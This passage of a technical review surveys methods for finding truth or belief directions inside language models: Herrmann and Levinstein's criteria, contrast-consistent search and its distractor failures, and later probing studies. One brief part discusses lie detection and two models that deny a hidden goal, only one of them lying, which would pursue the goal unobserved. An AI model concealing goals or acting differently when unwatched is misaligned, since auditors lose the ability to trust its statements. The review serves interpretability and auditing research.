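The last term is smallest when x = q, so a forecaster expects the highest score by reporting their actual confidence. A forecaster who is 70 per cent confident expects a score of 0.79 for reporting 70 per cent and 0.70 for reporting 100 per cent.

A belief variable is expected to be accurate because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But a model trained only on a consistent encyclopaedia of false geography might have a direction that sorts statements by whether they agree with the encyclopaedia. The direction could be coherent, work for every topic and guide all the model's answers, yet fail on accuracy. Most people would say that this model has false beliefs. Accuracy is therefore more useful for finding a belief variable than for defining one. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly start with true beliefs to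 establish a method that researchers could later use to find false ones. They also accept that, for a model trained on unusual data, it may be better to ask whether its beliefs are reasonable given that data.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), a probe for belief indicated whether an ordinary model would retract its answer, even when the probe's reading did not match whether the answer was correct. Changing the activations along the belief direction also changed how often the model retracted its answers.

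Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a direction represents belief, because researchers can only measure it on statements whose truth is settled, which excludes statements like "Humans have free will". Among settled statements, the true ones are usually also those that scientists accept and that people can check online, so a direction that tracked either property would also score well.

#### Coherence

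To be coherent, a representation must cover logical combinations of statements and follow the rules of logic or probability. It should also give the same result for sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup".

Suppose a direction assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Paris is in France", 0.7 to "Proust was a French author" and 0.75 to the two joined by "and". All three statements are true and have probabilities above 0.5, so the direction classifies them correctly. But the combined statement can't be more probable than either of its parts, so its probability must be between 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 and 0.7. A direction could make many errors of this kind and still work across topics and influence what the model writes. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so small errors needn't rule out belief.

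Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model's confidence in "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, many false descriptions of the world are also coherent. Ten logically independent statements allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coherent combinations of true and false, only one of which matches the actual world.

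Coherence is also hard to measure through a probe. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that training penalises the probe, but not the language model, for poor probabilities. A probe's output of 0.8 therefore need not mean that the model is 80 per cent confident. The choice of probe can affect the results too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its analysis with two other linear probes. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, gave coherence results much like those of the original probe, but the difference of means gave clearly different ones. Some of the incoherence that researchers measure may therefore come from the probe.

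#### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the representation and the rule for decoding it to be the same across subjects. In the extreme case, a single direction at one layer would represent truth for every sentence.

A representation could fail only this criterion. For example, true statements about cities might have positive positions on a line, while true statements about plants have negative ones. Later layers could take the subject into account and use the line correctly, so the representation could still meet the other three criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein count such a reversal as a change in the decoding rule. A researcher wouldn't know which end of the line meant "true" for a new subject. This matters because the main reason to read a model's beliefs is to learn about cases where we don't already know the answer.

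*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests truth directions on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics to see how widely they apply. It also includes conversations in which the user expects false claims, so a true reply counts as a lie. A direction for honesty and a direction for truth should give different results on those replies.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. For example, a model might judge A and B separately in earlier layers and the conjunction "A and B" in a later one, so that no single layer contains all its judgements. But if a method could predict where to look for each sentence and worked across many subjects, the representation would still count as highly uniform.

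#### Use

Use requires the model to rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple outside in the rain to stay dry. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the direction plays the role of a belief.

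A belief variable has to guide the model's answers in the way that a belief should, not just change the output. Suppose that a model uses its truth signal only to decide how formally to write, because false statements were more common in casual text during training. The signal could be accurate, coherent and uniform, but changing it would affect only the formality of the model's writing.

It is often hard to say how changing a belief should affect a model's output. By contrast, if a researcher changes the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". A change in belief has no such fixed result because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from knowing the facts but use them to write different things. To test whether a model uses a direction as a belief, researchers therefore need some idea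 of what the model is trying to do.

### Hard cases

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria can be applied to cases where it is less clear whether to speak of belief.

| Case | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer on a wall | Yes | Only for statements about temperature | No | No |
| A model's record of what a character believes | Only when the character is right | Possibly | Possibly | Mainly for questions about the character |
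| A truth signal that nothing reads | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate mechanisms for different subjects | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes |

Something can track a fact without believing it, as a thermometer does. Its reading depends causally on temperature, so it meets both conditions for a valid measurement. If we connect it to a boiler, its reading also has a use. But it still can't represent "It is above 20 degrees and Proust was French". A direction that sorts only statements about the locations of cities would be much closer to a thermometer than to a general belief variable.

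Characters raise a different problem, because a model can represent a belief it doesn't share. Suppose a story says that Maya thinks the shop is open, although it closed at noon. The model has to keep track of both Maya's belief and the fact that the shop is closed. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026) describes how a model does this. The model first looks up a marker for the state of the object the character has in mind, then uses the marker to retrieve the word for that state. If the story says that one character can see another, the model creates another marker and uses it to update the observer's beliefs.

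If the characters in a test set are always right, a direction that tracks their beliefs will look the same as one that tracks the model's own. Researchers have found probes that followed a character's opinion instead of the truth. Stories in which characters are wrong can reveal this confusion, and so can an intervention. For example, if a character named Maya believes a shop is open, changing the model's record of her belief should change its answer about where she will go, but not its advice to someone else about whether the shop is open.

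A truth signal that a model never uses can still be a real variable with a single cause. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals epiphenomenal. It would be very hard to show that a model never uses a signal, though, because an intervention that has no effect on its answers about cities might still affect a plan or a piece of advice. It is easier to show that the model doesn't use the signal for a particular task.

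A model might check claims about geography with one mechanism and claims about arithmetic with another, and use both results when it answers, without any shared direction for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of belief. So if researchers fail to find a truth direction, the model may still have beliefs that a single probe can't read.

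### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Some philosophers would reject the search for an internal variable. On their view, to believe that it is raining is to behave in certain ways, such as taking an umbrella if you want to stay dry. Decision theorists have shown how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from their choices. For example, someone who would rather get a dollar if P is true than if Q is true thinks P is more likely. People also understood one another's beliefs long before anyone could examine a brain.

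Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, but they argue that it makes sense to look for evidence of belief inside a language model. It isn't clear that a model has preferences, and it can't be paid for a successful bet. Its behaviour is almost entirely text, while its internal states are completely open to measurement. This argument was stronger in 2024, when they could say that models didn't make long-term plans. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, which gives observers much more behaviour to interpret.

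Behavioural tests can also distinguish more cases than a single question would. Researchers at Anthropic gave models false facts, either in a prompt or by training them on documents that presented the facts as true. When challenged, the prompted models gave up the false facts, while the trained models kept them. After nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, one trained model still gave the standard temperature for baking cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then used truth probes to check whether the models represented the implanted facts the same way as genuine knowledge.

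The four criteria don't include stability of this kind. Bayesians hold that someone who learns E should change their confidence in A from P₀(A) to P₀(A | E), the probability of A given E. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss adding a requirement about how beliefs change over time, but leave the question open until methods for studying such changes improve.

The case for looking inside a model is strongest when different internal states produce the same behaviour. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* adapts an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared people who speak the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephant shapes, whose branches inside can be quite different. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny the same hidden goal, although only one is lying. A philosopher who defines belief by behaviour can reply that the two would act differently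 in some other situation, such as one where the liar could pursue the goal unobserved. That is a good reply to the claim that belief must be internal, but an auditor may not be able to create the situation safely, and an internal measurement could give a warning before it arises.

Internal evidence can't completely replace behavioural evidence. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual method for finding a belief inside a model. Researchers list the functions that beliefs normally have, then check whether a candidate state performs them. Much of that list comes from observing how believers behave. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

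### A test of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested the four criteria on language models that generate text one token at a time. They presented their paper, *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained linear probes on activations from whole layers and on the outputs of single attention heads, the units within each layer that draw information from other tokens. They also used controls, which in such studies usually check that a probe hasn't merely learned to fit its labels.

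| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the probes distinguish true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Probes with calibrated probabilities, and probes tested across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Whether training on varied data gives a direction that is consistent across subjects | Yes |
| Use | Changing activations along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

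The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support the claim that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. One such account is minimal functionalism, a form of the view that a state is a belief if it plays the right causal role.

This is better evidence than a separation between true and false statements, because it includes interventions. But coherence was only moderate, and a direction that reliably changes behaviour may not have the effects a belief should have. The uniformity result also depends on varied training data, which can produce a consistent direction even when a model has no shared variable for truth.

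Suppose that true and false statements about cities lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while those about plants lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that truth has a separate axis for each subject. A probe trained on both subjects can learn the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), which puts every true statement at 0.71 and every false one at −0.71. Changing activations along the diagonal would affect both axes, so it could change the model's answers on both subjects. The diagonal would then seem to meet the criteria of accuracy, uniformity and use, although the model computes truth separately for cities and plants.

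Testing the probe on a third subject, such as chemistry, can reveal the difference. If truth about chemistry has its own axis, perpendicular to the other two, every chemistry statement is at zero on the diagonal and the probe can only guess. If the model has one variable for truth, the probe should work on chemistry without further training. Mendozza and Søgaard's tests across datasets are relevant to this question and contributed to the moderate result for coherence. That result would fit a variable that is only partly shared between subjects, but it could also reflect differences in how the datasets phrase their statements.

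## Finding knowledge without labels, and finding something else

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people think rather than what the model believes, and there are no labels for questions that nobody can answer. Some researchers have therefore looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their best-known method seemed to find one, but other researchers later showed that it can find whatever yes-or-no property of the questions stands out most in the activations.

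### Contrast pairs

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) start with questions that have two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" They write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No" (or "positive" and "negative" for a film review). Exactly one version is right, and nobody has to know which. The model processes both versions, which gives two activations for each question, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

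These activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because the texts end in different words. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average of all the h⁺ from each h⁺, and the average of all the h⁻ from each h⁻. Suppose that "Yes" contributes (5, 0) to an activation and "No" contributes (−5, 0), while being true contributes (0, 1) and being false contributes (0, −1). Before normalisation, the answer word accounts for 25 times as much variance as truth. If "Yes" is right for half of the questions, the two averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and subtracting them leaves only the contribution of truth.

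### Contrast-consistent search

The method then trains a linear probe on the normalised activations. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could meet this condition by outputting 0.5 for everything. The confidence penalty discourages this because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

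| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same total penalty, so a confident "Yes" and a confident "No" do equally well whichever answer is right. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The penalties do not determine which side of 0.5 means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues test both options and keep the more accurate one.

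They tested the search on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Across five models, it was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both answers were equally common, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. These averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because its training had included most of the datasets. A probe trained on one dataset also tended to work on others, even when the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "positive" and "negative".

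One experiment suggested that the search could find knowledge that a model's answers did not show. Burns and colleagues began their prompts with several incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of the search rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. But the model behaved in much the same way when the opening answers were correct, so the unusual prompt format, rather than an attempt to imitate mistakes, may have lowered its accuracy.

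### The principal component does almost as well

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that drops both penalties. They computed the difference between the normalised h⁺ and h⁻ for each question, found the dominant direction (the first principal component) of these differences, and split the questions at zero along it. This method was right 70.1 per cent of the time, against 71.2 per cent for the search. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by Scott Emmons that the simpler method is about 97 to 98 per cent as effective. Guessing would be right half the time, so a stricter comparison counts only the improvement over guessing. By that measure, the simpler method is about 95 per cent as effective as the search.

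The similarity follows from what variance measures. Let X and Y be the positions of the normalised h⁺ and h⁻ along some direction. Both average zero over the questions, so

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E is the average. Laurito and colleagues point out that the first two terms are large when the positions lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance among the pair differences will therefore tend to have low penalties too.

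Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods' predictions and found that they agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Two independent methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions. Some extra agreement is expected, because some questions are easier than others for any method. But together with the algebra, the result suggests that contrast-consistent search is mostly an indirect way to find a dominant direction.

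Burns and colleagues interpreted the success of the principal component more hopefully, as a sign that truth is a prominent feature in language models and therefore easy to find. That interpretation is reasonable as long as no more prominent feature varies among the questions.

### Any yes-or-no feature has the lowest possible penalty

The case for the search rested on the idea that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the penalties do not single out truth at all. Take any feature f that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

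p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f

The consistency penalty is [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = [f − f]² = 0. The confidence penalty is min(f, 1 − f)², which is also zero because either f or 1 − f is zero. The total penalty is therefore zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's prediction for the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is f. A probe that detects whether the number of letters is even does as well on this measure as a probe that detects the truth.

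A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be converted into one that gives any other set of yes-or-no answers with exactly the same total penalty. The conversion replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ for each question where the old answer differs from the desired one. The quantity inside the consistency penalty only changes sign, so its square stays the same. The confidence penalty also stays the same, because the proof uses a corrected version that treats probabilities near one like probabilities near zero. Without this correction, low probabilities are penalised less, and a probe that had to give every statement the same probability would do best at 0.4. The correction makes 0.6 equally good.

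The theorems show that such probes exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit almost any pattern of answers to a thousand questions, but an arbitrary pattern would not carry over to new questions. The probe found in practice therefore depends on which features the model represents and how strongly.

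### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see what the methods find. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter model T5, one of which had extra training to follow instructions. The methods were contrast-consistent search, the principal component, and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which set the probe's starting values in contrast-consistent search.

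The simplest distraction was a random word added after the answer. Half of the film review prompts ended in "Banana" and the other half in "Shed". Without these words, all three methods distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well using Chinchilla's activations. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. The principal component and the clusters now mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed". The consistency probes split into groups, and a substantial number identified the random word with 100 per cent accuracy.

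The effect varied by task and model. When Chinchilla had to choose the topic of a text, the largest difference in its activations still matched the right answer, so the principal component and the clusters remained accurate. The version of T5 that could follow instructions was also less affected. The original T5 showed a different kind of failure on the topic task. Every unsupervised method performed close to chance, although a probe trained with labels could solve the task. The activations contained the answer, but not in a direction prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

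### How a random word survives normalisation

The random-word result is puzzling at first because both versions of a question end in the same random word, so subtracting their activations should cancel the word's effect. The explanation involves the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, multiplying the two features gives the same information.

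Let a be the answer in the text (1 for "positive", −1 for "negative"), r the real sentiment of the review, and b the random word (1 for "Banana", −1 for "Shed"). The text is true when a matches r, so its truth is the product ar. The table shows what happens to each feature when r and b are balanced.

| Feature | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | Difference | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
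| Answer word, a | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Random word, b | b | b | 0 | 0 |
| Truth of the text, ar | r | −r | 2r | 2r |
| Answer word combined with random word, ab | b | −b | 2b | 2b |

Normalisation removes a, and taking the difference removes b. But if the model also has a direction for ab, the differences along it depend on which random word the question has. Truth survives for the same reason. The first principal component follows whichever of the two, the random word or truth, separates the activations more widely. Laurito and colleagues give a more general version of this explanation.

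It requires the model to represent ab, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Having directions for a and b doesn't guarantee a direction for ab. The four combinations of a and b lie at the corners of a square, with ab equal to 1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two, so no straight line separates the two pairs. The model would have to compute the product and give it its own direction.

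Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, claimed that language models quite generally represent XORs of features, even for combinations they have no apparent use for. Sam Marks, who had raised concerns about the experiments, thought the claim was "absolutely bonkers" and set out to refute it, but he reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right.

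The finding can't extend to every combination. Twenty features have more than a million exclusive-or combinations of two or more features, far too many for each to have a separate direction in a few thousand dimensions. Marks considers the possibility that the combinations are by-products of other useful calculations and take up no extra capacity. A comment on the post suggests that this could happen when a model calculates many features in the same dimensions. The model's output for one feature then depends slightly on which others are present, and this interference can look like an exclusive-or.

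The dispute matters for truth directions because a more thorough normalisation would not solve the problem. In a contrast pair, truth is an exclusive-or because it depends on whether the answer in the text matches the right answer. Normalisation that removed every combination of the answer word with a property of the question would therefore remove truth too. The polarity-sensitive direction in the two-dimensional account of truth has the same form, since it is the product of truth and polarity.

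### Alice's opinion

Real prompts are unlikely to end with a random word like "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. They introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive". Her opinion was random, so it gave no information about the review's sentiment. In Chinchilla and the original T5, after a single mention of Alice's opinion, all the unsupervised methods usually predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned version of T5 showed a similar effect only after her opinion was repeated several times.

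Farquhar and colleagues warn that the results have a simpler explanation than a variable for what Alice believes. The prompt contains Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", and then the answer, which is also "positive" or "negative". A feature that depends only on whether the two words match would give exactly the same results. In the notation above, this feature is the product of Alice's word and the answer word, so it would survive normalisation. The experiment therefore shows that the dominant direction doesn't track the review's sentiment, but leaves open what it does track.

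A third experiment removed the matching words by leaving Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt began with examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, with the explanation that she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the consistency probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The principal component and the clusters were accurate on both kinds of text.

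This case is less clearly a failure. Each prompt ended with a sentence about what Alice says, such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'", so a probe that predicted her wrong answer may have correctly judged whether that sentence was true. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the result on three other models. In Mistral-7B, no probe followed Alice's implied opinion, and the principal component classified texts about companies perfectly. The model's own answers did follow her opinion, and their accuracy on these texts fell from 96 to 39 per cent. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Chinchilla, which is about ten times as large as Mistral-7B, represents Alice's opinion more distinctly.

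Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different groups and individuals believe would help a model predict text from the internet. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so stricter consistency conditions would not necessarily exclude them.

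### The wording of the prompt

In the last of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added no distraction and compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The plain prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The second first gave instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. For Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave worse results than the other two, especially with the principal component and the clusters. In the other models, the differences were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such details of the prompt.

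Laurito and colleagues found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and repeated the comparison with another dataset, CommonClaim. For Mistral-7B, the principal component was right 66 per cent of the time with the plain prompt and 79 per cent with either set of instructions. A probe trained with labels reached 81 per cent with each of the three prompts. Training with labels therefore made it possible to recover the answers from the activations about equally well whatever the prompt, but the wording affected how closely the dominant direction matched them.

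### Cluster normalisation

Someone who knew that half of the prompts ended in "Banana" could easily solve this by normalising the "Banana" and "Shed" questions separately. Within each group b is constant, so the differences along ab are constant too. Subtracting the group's average removes them but keeps the differences in truth, which still varies within the group.

Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalisation to find such groups automatically. The method averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels everything that depends on the answer word, including whether the text is true. It then uses a clustering algorithm to group questions with similar averages, and normalises each group separately. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B on film reviews with distractions.

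| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method clearly helps with random words. With Alice's opinion, it helps the search but hardly changes the principal component. It did not change the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues do not expect it to distinguish the model's own knowledge from that of a simulated character.

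The method could also remove the information about truth that it is meant to find. It relies on the assumption that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. But a model can represent the sentiment of a review before it reaches the answer, and that representation would be the same in both versions. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, r would be constant within each group, and normalisation would remove the information about truth along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues report that the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

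### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used more realistic distractions and tested a wider range of methods. For one group of methods, they used labels only from an easy task, training a probe on true and false comparisons of numbers in the hope that it would also work on harder questions. They ran the distraction tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

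In one test, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The prompt mentioned that a professor had given an answer that matched one of the solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results fit the idea that more prominent distractions reduce accuracy more. When the prompt included the professor's opinion, cluster normalisation did not perform appreciably better than ordinary normalisation.

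In the other tests, the prompt specified which of two properties to detect. One dataset contained political claims from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a claim was left-wing, every method mostly tracked political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the claim was factually correct, almost every method still tracked political leaning more closely than correctness, including the probe trained on number comparisons. Political claims can be hard to check from memory, so the model may also have lacked the knowledge. But the result was similar for comments on news articles, which the model should be able to judge without outside facts. When the prompt asked about sexually explicit content, all but one of the unsupervised and easy-label methods tracked toxicity about as closely as explicit content, or more closely. The exception repeatedly used the model's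 own answers as examples in new prompts.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many directions would be more reliable than using the dominant one. They built ensembles from 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading principal components of the pair differences. To combine them by consensus, they reversed any direction that disagreed with the others on more than half of the examples. They also tried giving more weight to directions that did well on the easy number comparisons, so that a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task counted about 55 times as much as one with 0.5.

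Only the ensembles of principal components did not favour political leaning over factual correctness. This suggests that less dominant components contained information about correctness. But no method was reliable across all the tests. Giving every direction in an ensemble the same variance, so that the largest ones could not dominate, lowered accuracy in the test with the professor.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on claims that have no factual answer. They mixed statements of political values with solutions to maths problems and used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. A good measure of belief should give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the values. They calculated how much of the variance in the scores came from differences among the maths solutions, which would be 50 per cent if the two kinds of statement had identical scores. Some methods separated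 right from wrong solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but the maths share of the variance was below 60 per cent for all the unsupervised and easy-label methods. In practice such errors could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods on questions they could not check.

### What balanced answers supply

An unlabeled dataset can still contain information about which answers are right. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) argue that a method that depends on this balance is not truly unsupervised, because balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers.

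Normalisation explains the dependence. If "Yes" is always right, r is always 1 and the difference along the truth direction is the same for every question, so subtracting the averages removes it. If "Yes" is right 99 per cent of the time, the variance formula gives a variance along the truth direction that is only 4 per cent of what it would be if "Yes" and "No" were right equally often. Other features can then easily become dominant.

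Canavan and colleagues confirmed only part of this prediction. When all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, contrast-consistent search and the principal component did much worse than with a balanced set. When all the solutions were wrong, both methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. The same algebra predicts that they should fail in this case too, so the simple account of normalisation is incomplete.

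### What the pairing supplies

In July 2026, Vicidomini studied 14 fairly small models using a different kind of pair, in which the two sentences differ in one content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, let d be the activation of the true sentence minus that of the false one. The method chooses the unit-length direction v that maximises the sum of (v·d)² over all pairs.

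Vicidomini proves that the method doesn't need to know which sentence in each pair is true. Swapping the two sentences changes d to −d, which leaves (v·d)² the same. Labels are needed only to decide which end of the direction means "true" and to measure accuracy. But Vicidomini acknowledges that writing the pairs requires knowing the facts. With "Yes" and "No", one version must be right, but someone who didn't know the capital of Australia might pair Sydney with Melbourne, and both sentences would be false.

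In the example of four invented activations from the beginning, the choice of pairs alone determines whether we find truth or topic. The true and false statements about cities were at (4, 1) and (2, −1), and those about Spanish words were at (−2, 1) and (−4, −1). The dominant direction of these points separated cities from words. If we pair the true and false statements on each topic, both differences are (2, 2), and the dominant direction is the truth direction used in the construction. If we instead pair the two true statements with each other and the two false ones likewise, both differences are (6, 0), and the dominant direction is topic.

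Vicidomini's method also benefits from not subtracting the average difference. If d is the same for every pair, subtracting the average would leave nothing. Without the subtraction, d becomes the dominant direction. In effect, the method looks for whatever distinguishes true from false sentences most consistently and by the widest margin, much as the difference of means does with labels.

The resulting direction is still informative. On 45 pairs of common facts, it had an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 0.989 for a probe trained with labels. To check how much of this score came from picking the best layer, Vicidomini randomly swapped true and false within the pairs and repeated the whole procedure 200 times. The average AUROC was 0.588, and no repetition reached 0.938.

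The table gives results for seven of the models on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. It also shows how many of 200 facts from that dataset each model could complete correctly.

| Model | Facts completed, out of 200 | AUROC of the dominant direction | AUROC of a labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
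| Qwen2.5-3B | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66 | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 |

Among these four Qwen models, the direction works better in models that can complete more of the facts. This is some evidence that the direction depends on the model's knowledge and not just on the sentences' wording. The pattern does not hold across model families, since the Llama model completes the most facts but has a lower AUROC than four of the others. A more direct test would compare how well the direction works on facts that a single model can complete and on facts that it can't.

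The direction also depends on similar pairs. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, one dominant direction could not fit both datasets well, and its AUROC in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 0.638. The labelled probe still reached 0.841.

Mixing affirmative and negated sentences caused the clearest failure, because the dominant direction then followed polarity. As in the worked example with truth and polarity, the dominant direction is the longer of g, for truth, and p, for truth times polarity. In this model p was longer, even though every pair contained one true sentence and one false one.

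Pairing cancels whatever the two sentences share, but it can't separate truth from another property that differs within every pair. For example, the true sentence is often the more familiar one, and the pairs alone can't show whether the direction tracks truth or familiarity.

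## Truth directions found with labels and their rival explanations

A probe trained with labels gains nothing by relying on the word "Banana" if it ends half of the true statements and half of the false ones, because the word then doesn't help to predict the labels. But the probe may still track a property that correlates with truth in the training statements, as familiarity often does. To distinguish truth from such a property, researchers need statements that have one without the other.

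### Simple statements and transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark made the strongest early case for a truth direction in 2023. They used a few fixed templates to write sentences that a model would almost certainly understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". One set was about which countries cities are in, another was about the meanings of Spanish words, and two were about comparing numbers. Sentence structure and subject hardly vary within a set, so they add little variance to the model's activations there. They differ greatly between sets, so a direction that separates true from false sentences in several sets must reflect something the sets share.

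In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the first two principal components of each of these sets separated true statements from false ones. In the 13B model, the first component of the city statements also separated true from false in other sets, including messier ones that Marks and Tegmark took from earlier studies. But the plots depended on the choice of statements and on where the activation was recorded. A borrowed set of statements about companies formed three clusters, one for each sentence template. When Marks and Tegmark recorded the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, the leading components sometimes grouped the statements that ended in "China", true and false alike.

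The direction also differed between some sets. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model both separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features and larger models represent more abstract ones, possibly including truth. At an intermediate stage, a direction might represent only a close association between two words, such as "Beijing" and "China".

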